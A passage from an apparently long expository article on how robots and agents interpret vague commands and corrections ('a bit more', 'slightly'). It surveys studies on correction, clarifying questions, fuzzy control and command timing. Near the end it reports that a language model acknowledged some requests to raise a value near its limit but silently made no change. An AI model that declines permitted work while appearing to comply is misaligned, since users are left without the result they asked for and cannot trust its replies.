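Astra did better when it acted itself than when it passed subgoals to π0.5, which supports the claim that meaning can get lost when a model hands instructions to a separate policy. But Astra did best when it could both use the policy's movements and overrule them. The Galbot Team found the same on ten RoboDojo tasks, where Astra and π0.5 together succeeded 48% of the time and Astra alone 26%. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movement steps. On ten simpler tasks from another benchmark, Astra did slightly better alone, succeeding 98% of the time compared with 92% for the two together.

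This kind of cooperation is still slow because Astra has to check the proposals. When Wu and colleagues let Astra decide when to hand over to a trained policy, the average run time fell from 10.5 minutes to 4.4, but the success rate fell from 90% to 58.3%. Astra delegated most of the actions, even when the policy was unreliable.

Code is another way to separate slow thinking from fast action. In Toloka's test, a control program written by Astra was good at choosing the right objects but succeeded in only 30% of the harder scenes, compared with 90% for direct control. It failed mostly in cases the code did not cover, such as oddly shaped clamps.

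Zhang and colleagues had more success with code when they let Astra practise. Astra wrote a program that moved two simulated hands over a piano, sending new joint commands every 0.05 seconds. On the last of 33 attempts, the program scored 0.902 out of 1 on a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle", on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing notes. The researchers then moved the tune up two semitones without letting Astra revise the program, and the score fell to 0.683. A football program could run just as quickly, but if the opponents changed formation, the team might have to keep following the old program until the language model had written a new one.

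## Fifth view: settle the meaning through questions and corrections

If a player says "defend a bit more" without having decided on an amount, no translator can recover one from the sentence. Supporters of this view therefore treat any first interpretation as a guess. The agent acts on the guess or asks about it, and the player's response settles what the order meant.

They also argue that corrections are easier to interpret than the first instruction. Once the team has dropped back four metres, "more" means further than four metres, and "too much" rules out any larger change. This approach still needs the others, because software has to turn each correction into a setting, a goal or a movement.

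### Corrections as changes to a setting

Spiegel and Konidaris (2021), in *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs*, worked with robot skills that have adjustable numbers, such as the height and timing of a throw. In their method, called adverb-skill grounding, a person watches an attempt and comments with a phrase like "a little higher". The next setting is

τ_new = τ + Λ(l, τ)

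Here τ is the current setting, l is the phrase and Λ is a learned function that returns a change. Because Λ depends on both τ and l, the same phrase can produce different changes from different starting settings.

To train Λ, the software picks two settings at random and runs the skill with each. A labeller describes how the second attempt differs from the first, and the software stores that description with the difference between the two settings. Each description becomes a short list of numbers, in which "a little" counts as 1 and "much" as 3, so "a little higher and much more to the left" is [1, −3] before scaling.

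The researchers compared this with a standard search method that tries variations on the current setting and keeps those with the best scores.

| Simulated task | Labelled pairs | Attempts needed with phrases | Attempts needed with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw a ball at a wall | 30 | 2.1 | 34.1 |
| Slide a puck to a target | 50 | 3.6 | 16.3 |

Phrases need fewer attempts because they give the direction and rough size of the change needed, while a score only rates the attempt. The puck result is the better guide to what people could achieve, because paid workers labelled the puck pairs by comparing images, while a program labelled the ball throws with fixed rules. One phrase was worth about 4.6 scored attempts with the puck and 16.4 with the ball, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

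In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system called BRIDGE adjusts a robot that touches people by multiplying its settings instead of adding to them. GPT-4.1 turns each remark into multipliers for speed, force and attraction to a part of the body. An attraction above 1 pulls the robot's path closer, and one below 1 pushes it away. "Go faster" doubles the speed and "go slower" halves it. For words like "slightly" or "much", the model chooses a smaller or larger multiplier, up to about 3. It applies "a little more" to whatever changed last, and carries out "undo that" by reversing the last multiplier.

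Multipliers suit speed and force, which have a natural zero. They would work less well for Tencent's football settings, because doubling 0.5 gives the maximum and no multiplier can change a setting of zero.

In the user study, 18 people aged 74 to 90 directed the robot as it scratched their forearm, fed them applesauce and wiped their arm with a cloth. They guided the scratcher to a marked spot and raised the feeding speed to three or four times its slow starting value. The robot paused after each remark and took 1.7 seconds on average to apply the change. It also replied aloud, either to confirm the change or, for 17% of remarks, to ask a clarifying question. A silent version did about as well on task success and on how much in control people felt. But people were more confident that the speaking robot had understood them, and all 18 preferred it.

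A third version paused as if processing the remark but changed nothing. People noticed this in the scratching task, where they could see the target. In the wiping task, where they were adjusting the force, they rated this version about as successful as BRIDGE, and some reported changes in pressure that had not happened. So a request for "more" is informative only if the person can perceive what the last step did. A football player who orders more defending and then sees the team survive an attack could easily credit the order.

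### How far to move after each correction

Suppose the team has a single "defend" setting, which starts at 0.5. The player says "defend a bit more" and the software raises it to 0.7. "Too much" lowers it to 0.6, and "slightly more" raises it to 0.65. Each step is half the size of the one before. If the player has a fixed target between 0.5 and 0.7, the setting is within 0.2/2ⁿ of it after n corrections, or within about 0.006 after five. The rule uses only the direction of each correction, so the word "slightly" has no effect.

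Halving the step after every correction works only if the target stays fixed. After 0.65, the remaining steps are 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, which total 0.05, so the setting can never get past 0.7. If the opponents bring on another striker and the player now wants 0.8, repeating "more" will never get there. A single misheard correction could also put the target out of reach. A safer rule halves the step only when the player reverses direction, and enlarges it when they repeat themselves. That rule also produces 0.7, 0.6 and 0.65, but a further "more" then adds at least 0.05.

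The player must also be able to see the difference a step makes. In Tencent's tests, moving the spacing setting across its full range changed the number of passes by 45 a match. If the effect is even across the range, a step of 0.05 changes it by about two, which nobody would notice while playing. The software should probably stop shrinking the step well before it gets that small.

The rule also depends on the player judging only one thing. "Too much" might mean that the defenders are standing too deep or that nobody is attacking any more. Software with only one setting treats these complaints alike, but if it has several, it has to work out which setting to reduce.

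### Corrections to learned policies

A policy that turns camera images into movements may have no such setting to adjust. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses two policies to deal with this. The upper one chooses a short instruction, such as "pick up the bag", every four seconds, and the lower one turns it into movements of two robot arms. A person can say "stop" and then "move a bit to the left", which temporarily replaces the upper policy's instruction. The lower policy can follow such remarks because it learned from operators who said what they were about to do and then did it by remote control. "A bit" therefore means roughly the distance the operators moved the arms after saying it.

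The researchers tested the robot on three tasks: packing objects into a small plastic bag, preparing trail mix and cleaning a plate. Live corrections raised the success rate at the various stages by 15 to 50 percentage points. Shi and colleagues then trained the upper policy on the recorded corrections. After that, the robot working alone did 15 to 45 points better than at first, and it had begun to give itself instructions such as "open the gripper wider". But even with a person correcting it, the robot often failed because the lower policy couldn't always carry out a good instruction.

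Training an agent on corrections turns them into habits. This is useful when a correction teaches a better grip, but wrong when it expresses a temporary wish. If a customer asks a robot for more M&M's and the robot trains on that request, the next customer may get extra too. A football team trained on "defend a bit more for now" could start its next match defending. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a system that instead stores corrections in a written skill file, where outdated ones should be easier to find and remove.

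*Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) later broadened the range of corrections. A vision-language model looked at recorded moments and invented remarks that might have led to the robot's next action. Training on these remarks helped the upper model respond to comments like "that's not trash", which make sense only if it can see the object. The upper model reconsiders the instruction it gives every second, and immediately when someone speaks. After an interruption such as "leave it alone", the user can tell the robot when to return to its earlier task. An instruction meant only "for now" therefore has a clear end, but the user has to remember to announce it.

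A policy without suitable training may not respond to the meaning of corrections at all. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) made a simulated robot's arm drift off course and added advice such as "push right, slightly" to its instruction. The success rate fell from 42% to 16%. The policy moved the same way when the advice was reversed, so it was reacting to the presence of extra text rather than its meaning. They then gave the advice its own input and trained the policy on identical scenes in which different advice called for different movements. This raised the success rate to 84%. The advice came from Claude Opus 5.5, which was watching the robot, so the test doesn't show how well the policy would follow people's looser phrasing.

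The policy also did poorly when Zhang and colleagues changed its task partway through, completing the new task in only 7% of attempts. When the robot first retraced its movements, the figure rose to 91%. Retracing works on a tabletop where nothing has spilled or broken, but not in a football match, where earlier play can't be undone.

In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) sorted two robot policies' failed instructions by cause to see how many could be fixed by adjusting how much the robot did something. Only 22% to 23% were errors of this kind, such as a grasp that was slightly too shallow. In the rest, the robot had the wrong target or could not complete the plan.

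For errors of amount, their software turns a sentence like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief push, which it adds to the policy's own movement. "Slightly" means 30% to 50% of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 50% to 80%, and "much" means 80% to 100%. A real robot succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts in each of two pick-and-place tests after the researchers moved its base. With one sentence of correction for each failed run, it succeeded in all 30. But each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write, so it helped only later attempts, not the one in progress. A correction can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. When the software applied one to all 50 attempts at a simulated microwave task, five of the nine failures became successes, but eight of the 41 successes became failures.

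"More" and "less" are most useful once the agent is doing the right kind of thing. If the team has taken "defend" to mean chasing the ball, "less" will make it chase less but won't make it drop back. The person giving a correction may also be mistaken, so *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes that an agent should treat a factual correction as a hypothesis until its observations support or contradict it.

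### Deciding when to ask

An agent that has two plausible readings can ask which one the person meant, provided it recognises that there are two. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they understand vague commands unless something prompts them to seek clarification. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, addressed this overconfidence with KnowNo, which uses a statistical method called conformal prediction. It works as follows:

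1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers this as a multiple-choice question, which gives a probability for each option.
3. The developers have already done the same for N calibration cases in which they know the right answer. Each case has a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad mistake.
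4. The developers choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score q.
5. In a new case, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks.

With 400 calibration cases and an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. If that score is 0.8, the software keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. For "defend", the model might give 0.55 to dropping back, 0.30 to chasing the ball, 0.10 to keeping possession and 0.05 to everything else. Dropping back and chasing the ball both remain, so the agent asks. If the developers accepted more errors and the cut-off rose to 0.4, the team would drop back without asking.

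The guarantee is that

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

If a new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls in the first 341 is just over 85%. This holds even if the language model is poor, though a poor model leaves more options and asks more often. In practice, Ren and colleagues use a somewhat stricter cut-off to allow for an unlucky set of calibration cases. For tasks with several steps, they calibrate on whole sequences, because each step affects the next.

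The guarantee holds on average, not in every case, and it depends on new cases resembling those used for calibration. A football system calibrated on beginners' orders would have no guarantee with experienced players, who might use "defend" differently. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the robot can do what they choose.

| Real-robot test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question | Completed if it never asked |
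|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% | 38% |
| Kitchen tasks | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% | 51% |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan, but the kitchen robot completed fewer tasks because it couldn't always carry out its plans. The questions clearly helped, but KnowNo asked a lot of them. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that clarifications make up about 11% of exchanges when people follow one another's instructions. KnowNo's tests included many deliberately ambiguous requests, so it would probably ask less often in everyday use.

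Ivanova and colleagues also built a collection of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with an ambiguous and a clear version, and tested KnowNo and two similar methods on 800 examples from it. The methods tended to ask about nearly everything or nearly nothing, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate predictions in most cases. The tests used old models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current models might do better. The researchers also point out that a robot shouldn't ask about every missing detail. It should ask which mug someone wants, but it should know to wash the vegetables for a salad.

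A more recent method drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), the robot's policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a learned model predicts the result of each. A vision-language model then compares these results with the request to narrow down the options, which also include "none of the above". The robot acts if one result remains and asks for clarification if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and later trains on what they did.

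On ambiguous requests, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an earlier version that never asked. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. A "none of the above" option would also let Tencent's football translator warn players about requests that its settings can't express.

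Questions work better when an instruction has a few distinct readings than when it leaves an amount open. KnowNo's tests included requests to move "a few blocks", which could mean only a handful of whole numbers. But a defensive line could stop anywhere, so a question would have to offer arbitrary distances. It would usually be better for the agent to pick a distance and let the player correct it.

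### What a question costs

Most of these systems stop the agent during the exchange. BRIDGE pauses for 1.7 seconds, RoboThink's robot holds still for about eight while the language model generates its response, and users of Yell At Your Robot begin by saying "stop". A moving car can't pause like this, and at 15 metres per second it travels about 25 metres in 1.7 seconds. If a football player needs four seconds to hear and answer a question, each team-mate takes about 40 actions while the player thinks about the question instead of the match.

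Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, warn that questions people find hard to answer can bring wrong or uncertain replies, which then require more questions. Their system asks a short question about whichever visible feature, such as colour or shape, best narrows down the options. In football, "Drop back or chase the ball?" is easier to answer than "Thirty-six metres or thirty-eight?"

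A simple rule can help decide whether to ask at all. If the likeliest reading has probability p, a wrong reading costs L and a question costs c, a question that gets a correct answer is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose p is 0.75 and a misreading means ten seconds of poor play before the player corrects it. The expected loss is 2.5 seconds, which is less than the four seconds a question takes, so the team should act on its best guess. L is much larger for replacing a player because the team can't reverse it. KnowNo's error rate doesn't reflect this distinction, since it counts fetching the wrong mug and putting a metal bowl in a microwave as one error each. Adaptive Command, the StarCraft II assistant, limits interruptions by asking for the player's approval before a change of strategy.

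## Does a vague word stand for a stable amount?

An agent that acts on a guess and accepts corrections later still has to choose an amount. Some designers would fix it in advance, so that "a bit" always means the same step. Others would work it out each time from the speaker and the situation. A fixed step is easier for players to learn, but it can be absurd in some positions. Moving a team's defenders back four metres is a modest change when they are 40 metres from their own goal, but would crowd their goalkeeper if they were only ten metres out.

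### Thresholds and multipliers

Words like "tall", "expensive" and "defensive" are gradable, which means that things can have more or less of the quality. In one common theory, a gradable word applies to anything above a threshold. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, describe "expensive" in this way:

price(x) > θ

Here x is the object and θ is the threshold. Speakers don't state θ, so listeners infer it from a comparison class, the set of things the speaker has in mind. For example, $20 is expensive for a coffee but cheap for a watch.

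"Very" raises the threshold for a word like "expensive". In an older account that Bennett and Goodman discuss, the listener applies "expensive" twice. Suppose "expensive" picks out the highest-priced third of 90 laptops. Those 30 laptops become the new comparison class, and the highest-priced third of them, ten laptops, are "very expensive". "Very" has a stable meaning in this account, but the number of dollars it adds to the threshold depends on the prices being compared. This explains why the gap between "expensive" and "very expensive" is far larger for space stations than for coffee.

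The psychologist Norman Cliff found a different kind of stability. For *Adverbs as Multipliers* (Cliff, 1959), people rated phrases such as "extremely lovable" on a scale from unfavourable to favourable. Their ratings closely fitted the formula

x = c·s + K

where s is the rating of the adjective, c is a multiplier that belongs to the adverb, and K adjusts for where the scale puts its zero. The linguist Rick Nouwen, in *Vacuity in models of intensification*, lists the multipliers. This table applies some of them to "good", which had a rating of 1.078, and leaves out K.

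| Adverb | Multiplier | Rating with "good" |
|---|---|---|
| slightly | 0.555 | 0.60 |
| somewhat | 0.685 | 0.74 |
| quite | 1.042 | 1.12 |
| very | 1.317 | 1.42 |
| extremely | 1.593 | 1.72 |

The same multipliers worked for unfavourable words. They also explain why "unusually average" sounds odd, as Hersh and Caramazza (1976) point out in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*. "Average" is rated close to zero, so multiplying its rating changes almost nothing.

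Cliff's result is good evidence for a fixed scale, but it gives only the ratios between words, not the basic amount they multiply. It also concerns words used in descriptions rather than in commands to change something. If a developer decides that a plain "more" raises a setting by 0.1, Cliff's ratios would make "slightly more" raise it by about 0.056. The developer still needs another source for the 0.1, such as the labelled pairs of attempts from which Spiegel and Konidaris's software learned its amounts.

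Bennett and Goodman suggest that words like "very" and "extremely" may not mean any particular amount by themselves. In their model, a listener who hears a long or rare word assumes that the speaker had a reason for the extra effort, and infers a more extreme value. They analysed 29 people's guesses of the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers from descriptions with 40 adverbs. Guesses were higher for rarer adverbs and for longer ones, rising by about 9% with each extra syllable. However, length and rarity together accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in the guesses, which is weak support for the idea that length and rarity supply most of the meaning.

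A survey that Nouwen cites is harder to reconcile with a fixed scale. People who answered both versions of a question said they were satisfied with life on 3.92 days a week and "very satisfied" on 2.17. People who saw only the "very" version answered 3.68, close to the figure for plain "satisfied". "Very" made a clear difference only when people could contrast it with the plain wording. Similarly, a player who always says "a bit more" may not mean any particular size by it. If the player sometimes says "a lot more", there is better reason to treat "a bit" as small.

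### Fuzzy control

Long before language models, engineers could turn vague words into numbers using fuzzy sets, which Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley, introduced in 1965. Zadeh's *Theory of Fuzzy Sets* describes a fuzzy set as a class without a sharp boundary, to which an object can belong to any degree between 0 and 1. The membership function gives each object's degree.

For example, a football developer could define "the opponents' pressure is high" by the number of shots they have taken in the last ten minutes. The degree is 0 for one shot or fewer, 1 for five or more, and in between it is

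μ(x) = (x − 1) / 4

Two shots give 0.25 and four shots give 0.75. The developer then writes two rules. If pressure is high, raise the defence setting by 0.2. If pressure is not high, leave it alone. After four shots, "high" applies to degree 0.75 and "not high" to degree 0.25. A simple controller takes the weighted average of the two changes:

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.15

The setting therefore rises smoothly as the shots add up, with no sudden jump when pressure starts to count as high.

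Zadeh proposed that "very" squares the degree of membership. After four shots, pressure would be "very high" to degree 0.75², or about 0.56. But after five shots it would be both fully "high" and fully "very high", since 1² is 1. Hersh and Caramazza tested the proposal by showing 19 students black squares of 12 sizes and asking whether phrases such as "very large" applied to each. They took the proportion of "yes" answers as the degree of membership. "Very" seemed to shift the whole membership curve about two sizes towards the extreme. A shift fitted the answers a little better than a power function like Zadeh's, with an average error of 0.061 against 0.074.

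People also differed in how they used the phrases. Hersh and Caramazza tested four more students individually over five days. Three treated a "very very small" square as clearly small. The fourth used the phrases more like separate categories, so a perfect example of a "very very small" square counted as "small" only to degree 0.56. A membership function based on a group's average answers would be wrong for this student.

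Ebrahim Mamdani began using fuzzy rules to control machines in London in the 1970s. *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (Mamdani, 1974) describes using them to run a laboratory steam engine. *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (Mamdani and Assilian, 1975, reprinted 1999) reports that rules taken from a human operator worked far better than the researchers had expected.

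An industrial trial reported in *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (Mamdani and Gaines, 1976), a collection of workshop papers, showed how much depended on the scale behind the words. Carter and Hague, two engineers at British Steel, used a fuzzy controller to adjust the water in a mixture of iron ore and coke so that air could pass through it. The controller reduced fluctuations by 40% compared with manual control, while a conventional controller achieved 33% in a similar trial. On a later occasion, the fuzzy controller achieved only 23%. Halving the scale of its fuzzy sets raised the reduction to 38%. When the engineers doubled the scale instead, the controller stopped working and fluctuations increased slightly.

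So a word can stand for a stable amount if engineers tune it to one machine and one purpose. Some robots still use this approach with less mathematics. *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior* (Connell, 2019) describes a small forklift robot with a hand-written function that looks for words such as "slowly" and sets a speed. Neither method gives a developer reason to expect the amounts to suit another machine.

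### Three ways to raise a setting slightly

A developer who wants a fixed meaning for "slightly" still has to decide what stays fixed. If a setting runs from 0 to 1, "slightly more" could add 0.1 to it, multiply it by 1.2, or move it 20% of the way to 1. The software reduces any result above 1 to 1.

| Starting value | Add 0.1 | Multiply by 1.2 | Close 20% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
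| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 (clipped from 1.08) | 0.92 |

A developer who tests "slightly more" only from a setting of 0.5 will see no difference between adding a fixed amount, multiplying by a fixed factor, and closing a fixed fraction of the gap to the maximum. From 0.2, closing the gap raises the setting four times as much as multiplying does. From 0.9, adding and multiplying both raise the setting to the maximum, although the request was for only slightly more.

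The rules also diverge when the player repeats the order. After three requests from 0.5, adding gives 0.80, multiplying gives 0.86 and closing 20% of the gap gives 0.74. Multiplying reaches the maximum on the fourth request and adding on the fifth, while closing 20% of the gap never reaches it. If "slightly less" closes 20% of the gap to 0, a player who asks for slightly more and then slightly less moves the setting from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 0.48. Subtracting 0.1 or dividing by 1.2 would return it to 0.5.

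Adding suits a policy like Tencent's football agent, whose play changed almost linearly with four of its settings. Multiplying suits quantities that people judge by proportion. Bennett and Goodman cite evidence that people judge prices this way, so that $3 and $6 seem further apart than $1,543 and $1,546. Closing part of the gap to the maximum leaves room for further requests even when the setting is already high.

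For "defend a bit more", a sensible default might be to add 0.1 or close 20% of the gap to 1, whichever change is smaller. This raises 0.2 to 0.30, 0.5 to 0.60 and 0.9 to 0.92. The step is always 0.1 for settings up to 0.5, so a player can learn it, and then shrinks as the setting approaches 1.

### Ten degree words and one language model

A language model that translates vague words into amounts may not follow any rule its developers chose. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) measured how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, responds to ten degree words. The model had to set what share of their time a company's architects spend on innovation. It called a tool to divide each architect's time among three tasks, with shares that had to add up to 100%, and a separate program calculated the results.

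Some requests gave no starting value: "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation." Others stated the current share, one of ten values from 0% to 89%, and asked the model to increase it by the given degree. Tabach ran each combination 30 times in fresh sessions, first with the model's temperature (its randomness setting) at 0 and then at 0.7. Including a few control runs that asked for exact numbers, there were 6,620 runs. The model reproduced the exact numbers correctly, so the tool was not the source of the variation.

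Without a starting value, the ten words produced only five different medians at temperature 0.

| Word | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|
| moderately | 0.45 |
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 0.50 |
| considerably, substantially, significantly, drastically, dramatically | 0.60 to 0.70 |

The words were broadly in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.845 between their expected strength and the answers. But four words had the same effect, and "moderately" ranked below all of them. Tabach suggests that the model may have read "moderately" as a call for restraint. More randomness spread the answers out but did not restore the finer distinctions between words.

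These medians are hard to interpret as amounts, because the model had to choose a new level without being told the old one. An answer of 0.50 would be a slight increase from 0.45 but a large one from 0.10. Tabach also didn't test a request with no degree word, so the model may answer 0.50 to any request for more.

When the prompt included the starting value, the model's answers depended mainly on that value. The starting value accounted for 78.2% of the variation in the ranks of the answers, compared with 7.9% for the word. Tabach calculated these figures in separate tests, so they are not shares of one total.

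A word could stand for a stable amount even when the starting value accounts for most of the variation in these figures, because they describe the final level, which depends on the starting value, and not the size of the change. Suppose a program gave every word its own fixed amount, from 0.02 for "slightly" to 0.20 for "drastically". The starting value would still account for most of the variation in the final level, because starting values range from 0 to 0.89.

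The choice of word mattered much more at low starting values than at high ones. From 0% or 5%, the stronger words typically led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than the weaker ones. From 50%, the difference was 5 points. From 75%, every word from "slightly" to "drastically" produced a median of 80%. For starting values up to 25%, the word accounted for 65.3% of the variation and the starting value for 12.5%. For starting values between 32% and 75%, the word accounted for 6.5% and the starting value for 88.0%.

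Tabach also reports some oddly precise changes from uneven starting values. These changes exactly match the rule of closing 20% of the gap, as do two of the other results, though Tabach suggests that the precision may come from the model copying the format of the number in the prompt.

| Starting share | Reported change | 20% of the gap to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.164 | 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.164 |
| 0.32 | 0.136 | 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136 |
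| 0.53 | 0.094 | 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.094 |
| 0.75, all words | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| 0.89, "drastically" | 0.022 | 0.2 × 0.11 = 0.022 |

The model may have been taking a fifth of the time from each of the other two tasks, which would produce these numbers. Either way, much of its apparent inconsistency looks like a consistent rule of changing the amount by a share of the remaining room. But it often used the same share for different words.

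At 89%, the model made no change in 121 of the 300 runs at temperature 0. Each time, it acknowledged the request but didn't call the tool, usually citing the requirement that the shares add up to 100%. This happened in all 30 runs for each of "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", and in 29 of 30 for "dramatically", but only twice for "drastically". The weaker words always led to a small increase, so a user would get more by asking for a slight increase than for a significant one.

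Tabach acknowledges that the study tests one small model on one artificial task, using only requests for more. Tabach chose the order of the ten words, and only three of them appear in the standard grammar that inspired the scale. Nobody has checked the order against people's judgements.

### Should the starting value matter?

Tabach argues that vague words are unreliable as controls because their effect depends on the starting value, so users can't predict it. In a football match, the player usually can't see the current setting. If "defend a bit more" produces a large shift in one match and a barely visible one in the next, the player can't learn how to use it. If the phrase always changed the setting by the same amount, the player could at least count steps.

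However, people expect one another to take the situation into account. An assistant told to turn the heating up slightly will do less if the room is already hot. Thresholds in language often depend on a comparison class, and a listener who applied the same dollar threshold to "very expensive" coffee and "very expensive" space stations would have misunderstood the phrase. Tabach accepts that a system near its limit should respond differently from one far below it.

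The second argument justifies smaller steps near a limit, but not losing the differences between words. Software can shrink the steps and still keep those differences. Suppose a setting has a limit of 1, and "slightly" closes 10% of the gap to that limit, "moderately" 20% and "drastically" 50%. From 0.75, these give 0.775, 0.80 and 0.875. All the steps shrink as the setting rises, but from any given setting below the limit, "drastically" always adds more than "slightly". A developer could have the language model choose only where a word falls on the scale from "slightly" to "drastically", and leave the arithmetic to ordinary code.

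The missing responses at 89% are harder to judge. With only 11 points left, the model can't make a substantial increase, and saying so may be more honest than making a tiny change. A player would accept this from a coach, as long as the team said something. But context can't plausibly explain why the model refuses when told "dramatically" and makes an increase when told "drastically".

It is unclear whether people would do better. Tabach gave the model one word per session, with no memory of the others. Survey respondents in a similar position, who saw only the "very satisfied" question, hardly responded to "very". People asked just once to increase something, either "mildly" or "marginally", might also choose the same number. A fair comparison would test both people and models with one word at a time and with the whole scale in view. In the May 2026 paper, Tabach was still planning a survey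 of people and tests of other models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash.

A related study, *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), gives some idea of what to expect. It compares language models with 40 people on placing things along scales such as "cheap" to "expensive". However, it tests where things belong on a scale, and a player who says "a bit more" is asking for a change from the current position.

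*VAQUUM* (2025) examines how well phrases such as "many" and "a lot of" describe the objects in a picture. People's judgements depended mostly on the number of objects, but also on the objects' usual size and the area they covered. These factors also influenced LLaVA-OneVision, the model that agreed best with people, but only for "many" and "a lot of". They had no meaningful influence on the probabilities that BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Molmo gave to the phrases. If translators resemble these models, they may give context too little weight, which is the opposite of Tabach's complaint.

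Software can also calculate a comparison class from data. *Sentifiers* (Setlur and Kumar, 2020) describes one such system, built at Tableau, a charting software company. When a user asks which countries are "booming", the system picks a relevant column, such as income per person, and selects the countries at or above a cut-off. The cut-off is the median plus the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median. A football system could do the same with the team's own matches. If the team's defensive line has a median distance of 38 metres from goal and a median absolute deviation of four metres, "deep" would mean 34 metres or less.

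Setlur and Kumar showed users the range the system had chosen and let them change it with a slider. In a study with ten people, 69% of the interactions with this display changed a range, and another 23% added a column, which suggests that the system had missed part of what the user meant. The system kept each correction for the rest of the session. A football agent could likewise keep each player's corrections, starting with the developer's guess for "a bit" and replacing it with the amount that player usually wants.

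## Can a command keep its meaning while the situation changes?

Software could learn exactly how much a player means by "a bit" and still respond badly, because the match changes between the player's decision to speak and the team's response, and keeps changing afterwards. A command can therefore arrive too late, lose its original reason, stay in force after it stops being useful, conflict with another command, or reach an agent that can no longer change course.

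### Commands that arrive late

The distance an agent covers before it responds is its speed multiplied by the delay. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 12 metres in 0.6 seconds. A footballer sprinting at eight metres per second covers nearly five metres in that time, which is more than the four metres that "a bit" might mean for a defensive line.

The delay includes the time it takes to speak, which a faster translator can't shorten. Tencent's translator takes 0.094 seconds, but a person talking at 150 words a minute takes 2.4 seconds to say "defend a bit more for now". Each simulated footballer takes 24 actions in that time. *Premover* (2026) reports that on one set of simulated robot tasks, waiting for the whole instruction at speaking rate took 5.8 seconds on average, or about 66% of the total time.

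*Premover* describes a robot that starts moving before it has received the whole instruction. One component marks the part of the camera image that the words so far refer to, and another decides when there are enough words to act on. The robot can wait if its next movement depends on words that haven't arrived. Starting early works well when the first words narrow down the target. In the football order, "defend" comes first and "for now" comes last, so the team could start dropping back before receiving any indication that the change was temporary.

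### Commands whose reason has gone

Suppose a passenger tells a car to "take the left gap" in traffic. If the words take about 1.6 seconds to say and the software needs another 0.6 seconds to respond, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 44 metres between the first word and the response. The car has already passed the gap if it was 40 metres ahead when the passenger began to speak. It can still reach a gap that was 60 metres ahead, but another vehicle may have moved in. The software should therefore check that the gap is still open immediately before steering into it.

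Deciding what to do is harder if the gap has closed. A passenger who wanted to change lanes would be happy with the next gap, but one who wanted to overtake a particular lorry might not be. A command is easier to adapt when its purpose is clear. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments*, Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) told a wheeled robot to inspect a black vehicle at the end of a driveway, when the vehicle was at the beginning. The robot's language-model planner detected the mistake and found the vehicle in both runs. "Take the left gap" doesn't include a purpose, so the software would have to infer one or ask.

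### A slow translator and a fast policy

Systems usually handle delay the way the Bonn robot does, with a fast policy that keeps acting on its old values while a slow translator works out new ones. Without this division, an agent may act on outdated information, which may be part of the reason GPT-6 Astra missed objects on a conveyor belt.

The translator still works from a snapshot of the situation, so if it takes nine seconds, its numbers suit the scene of nine seconds ago. The policy receives only the numbers, so it can't detect when the reason for them has gone. If a football team gets a higher defence setting because the opponents have three forwards, it will keep that setting after one of those forwards is sent off. The Bonn robot's stored rules reduce this problem, because the translator can use them to calculate new weights when the scene changes. Even then, the method works only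 if the policy responds to new weights partway through a task.

### When "for now" ends

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, gave each command a limited life. A person guides a learning agent through a simple rescue game by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right". The researchers compare each word to a push, which friction gradually brings to a stop. In practice, friction is a counter:

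number of steps = duration in seconds × steps per second

The suggested starting duration is two to eight seconds, or 20 to 80 actions in the football simulator. The recommended minimum is half a second, because people may not notice a shorter response.

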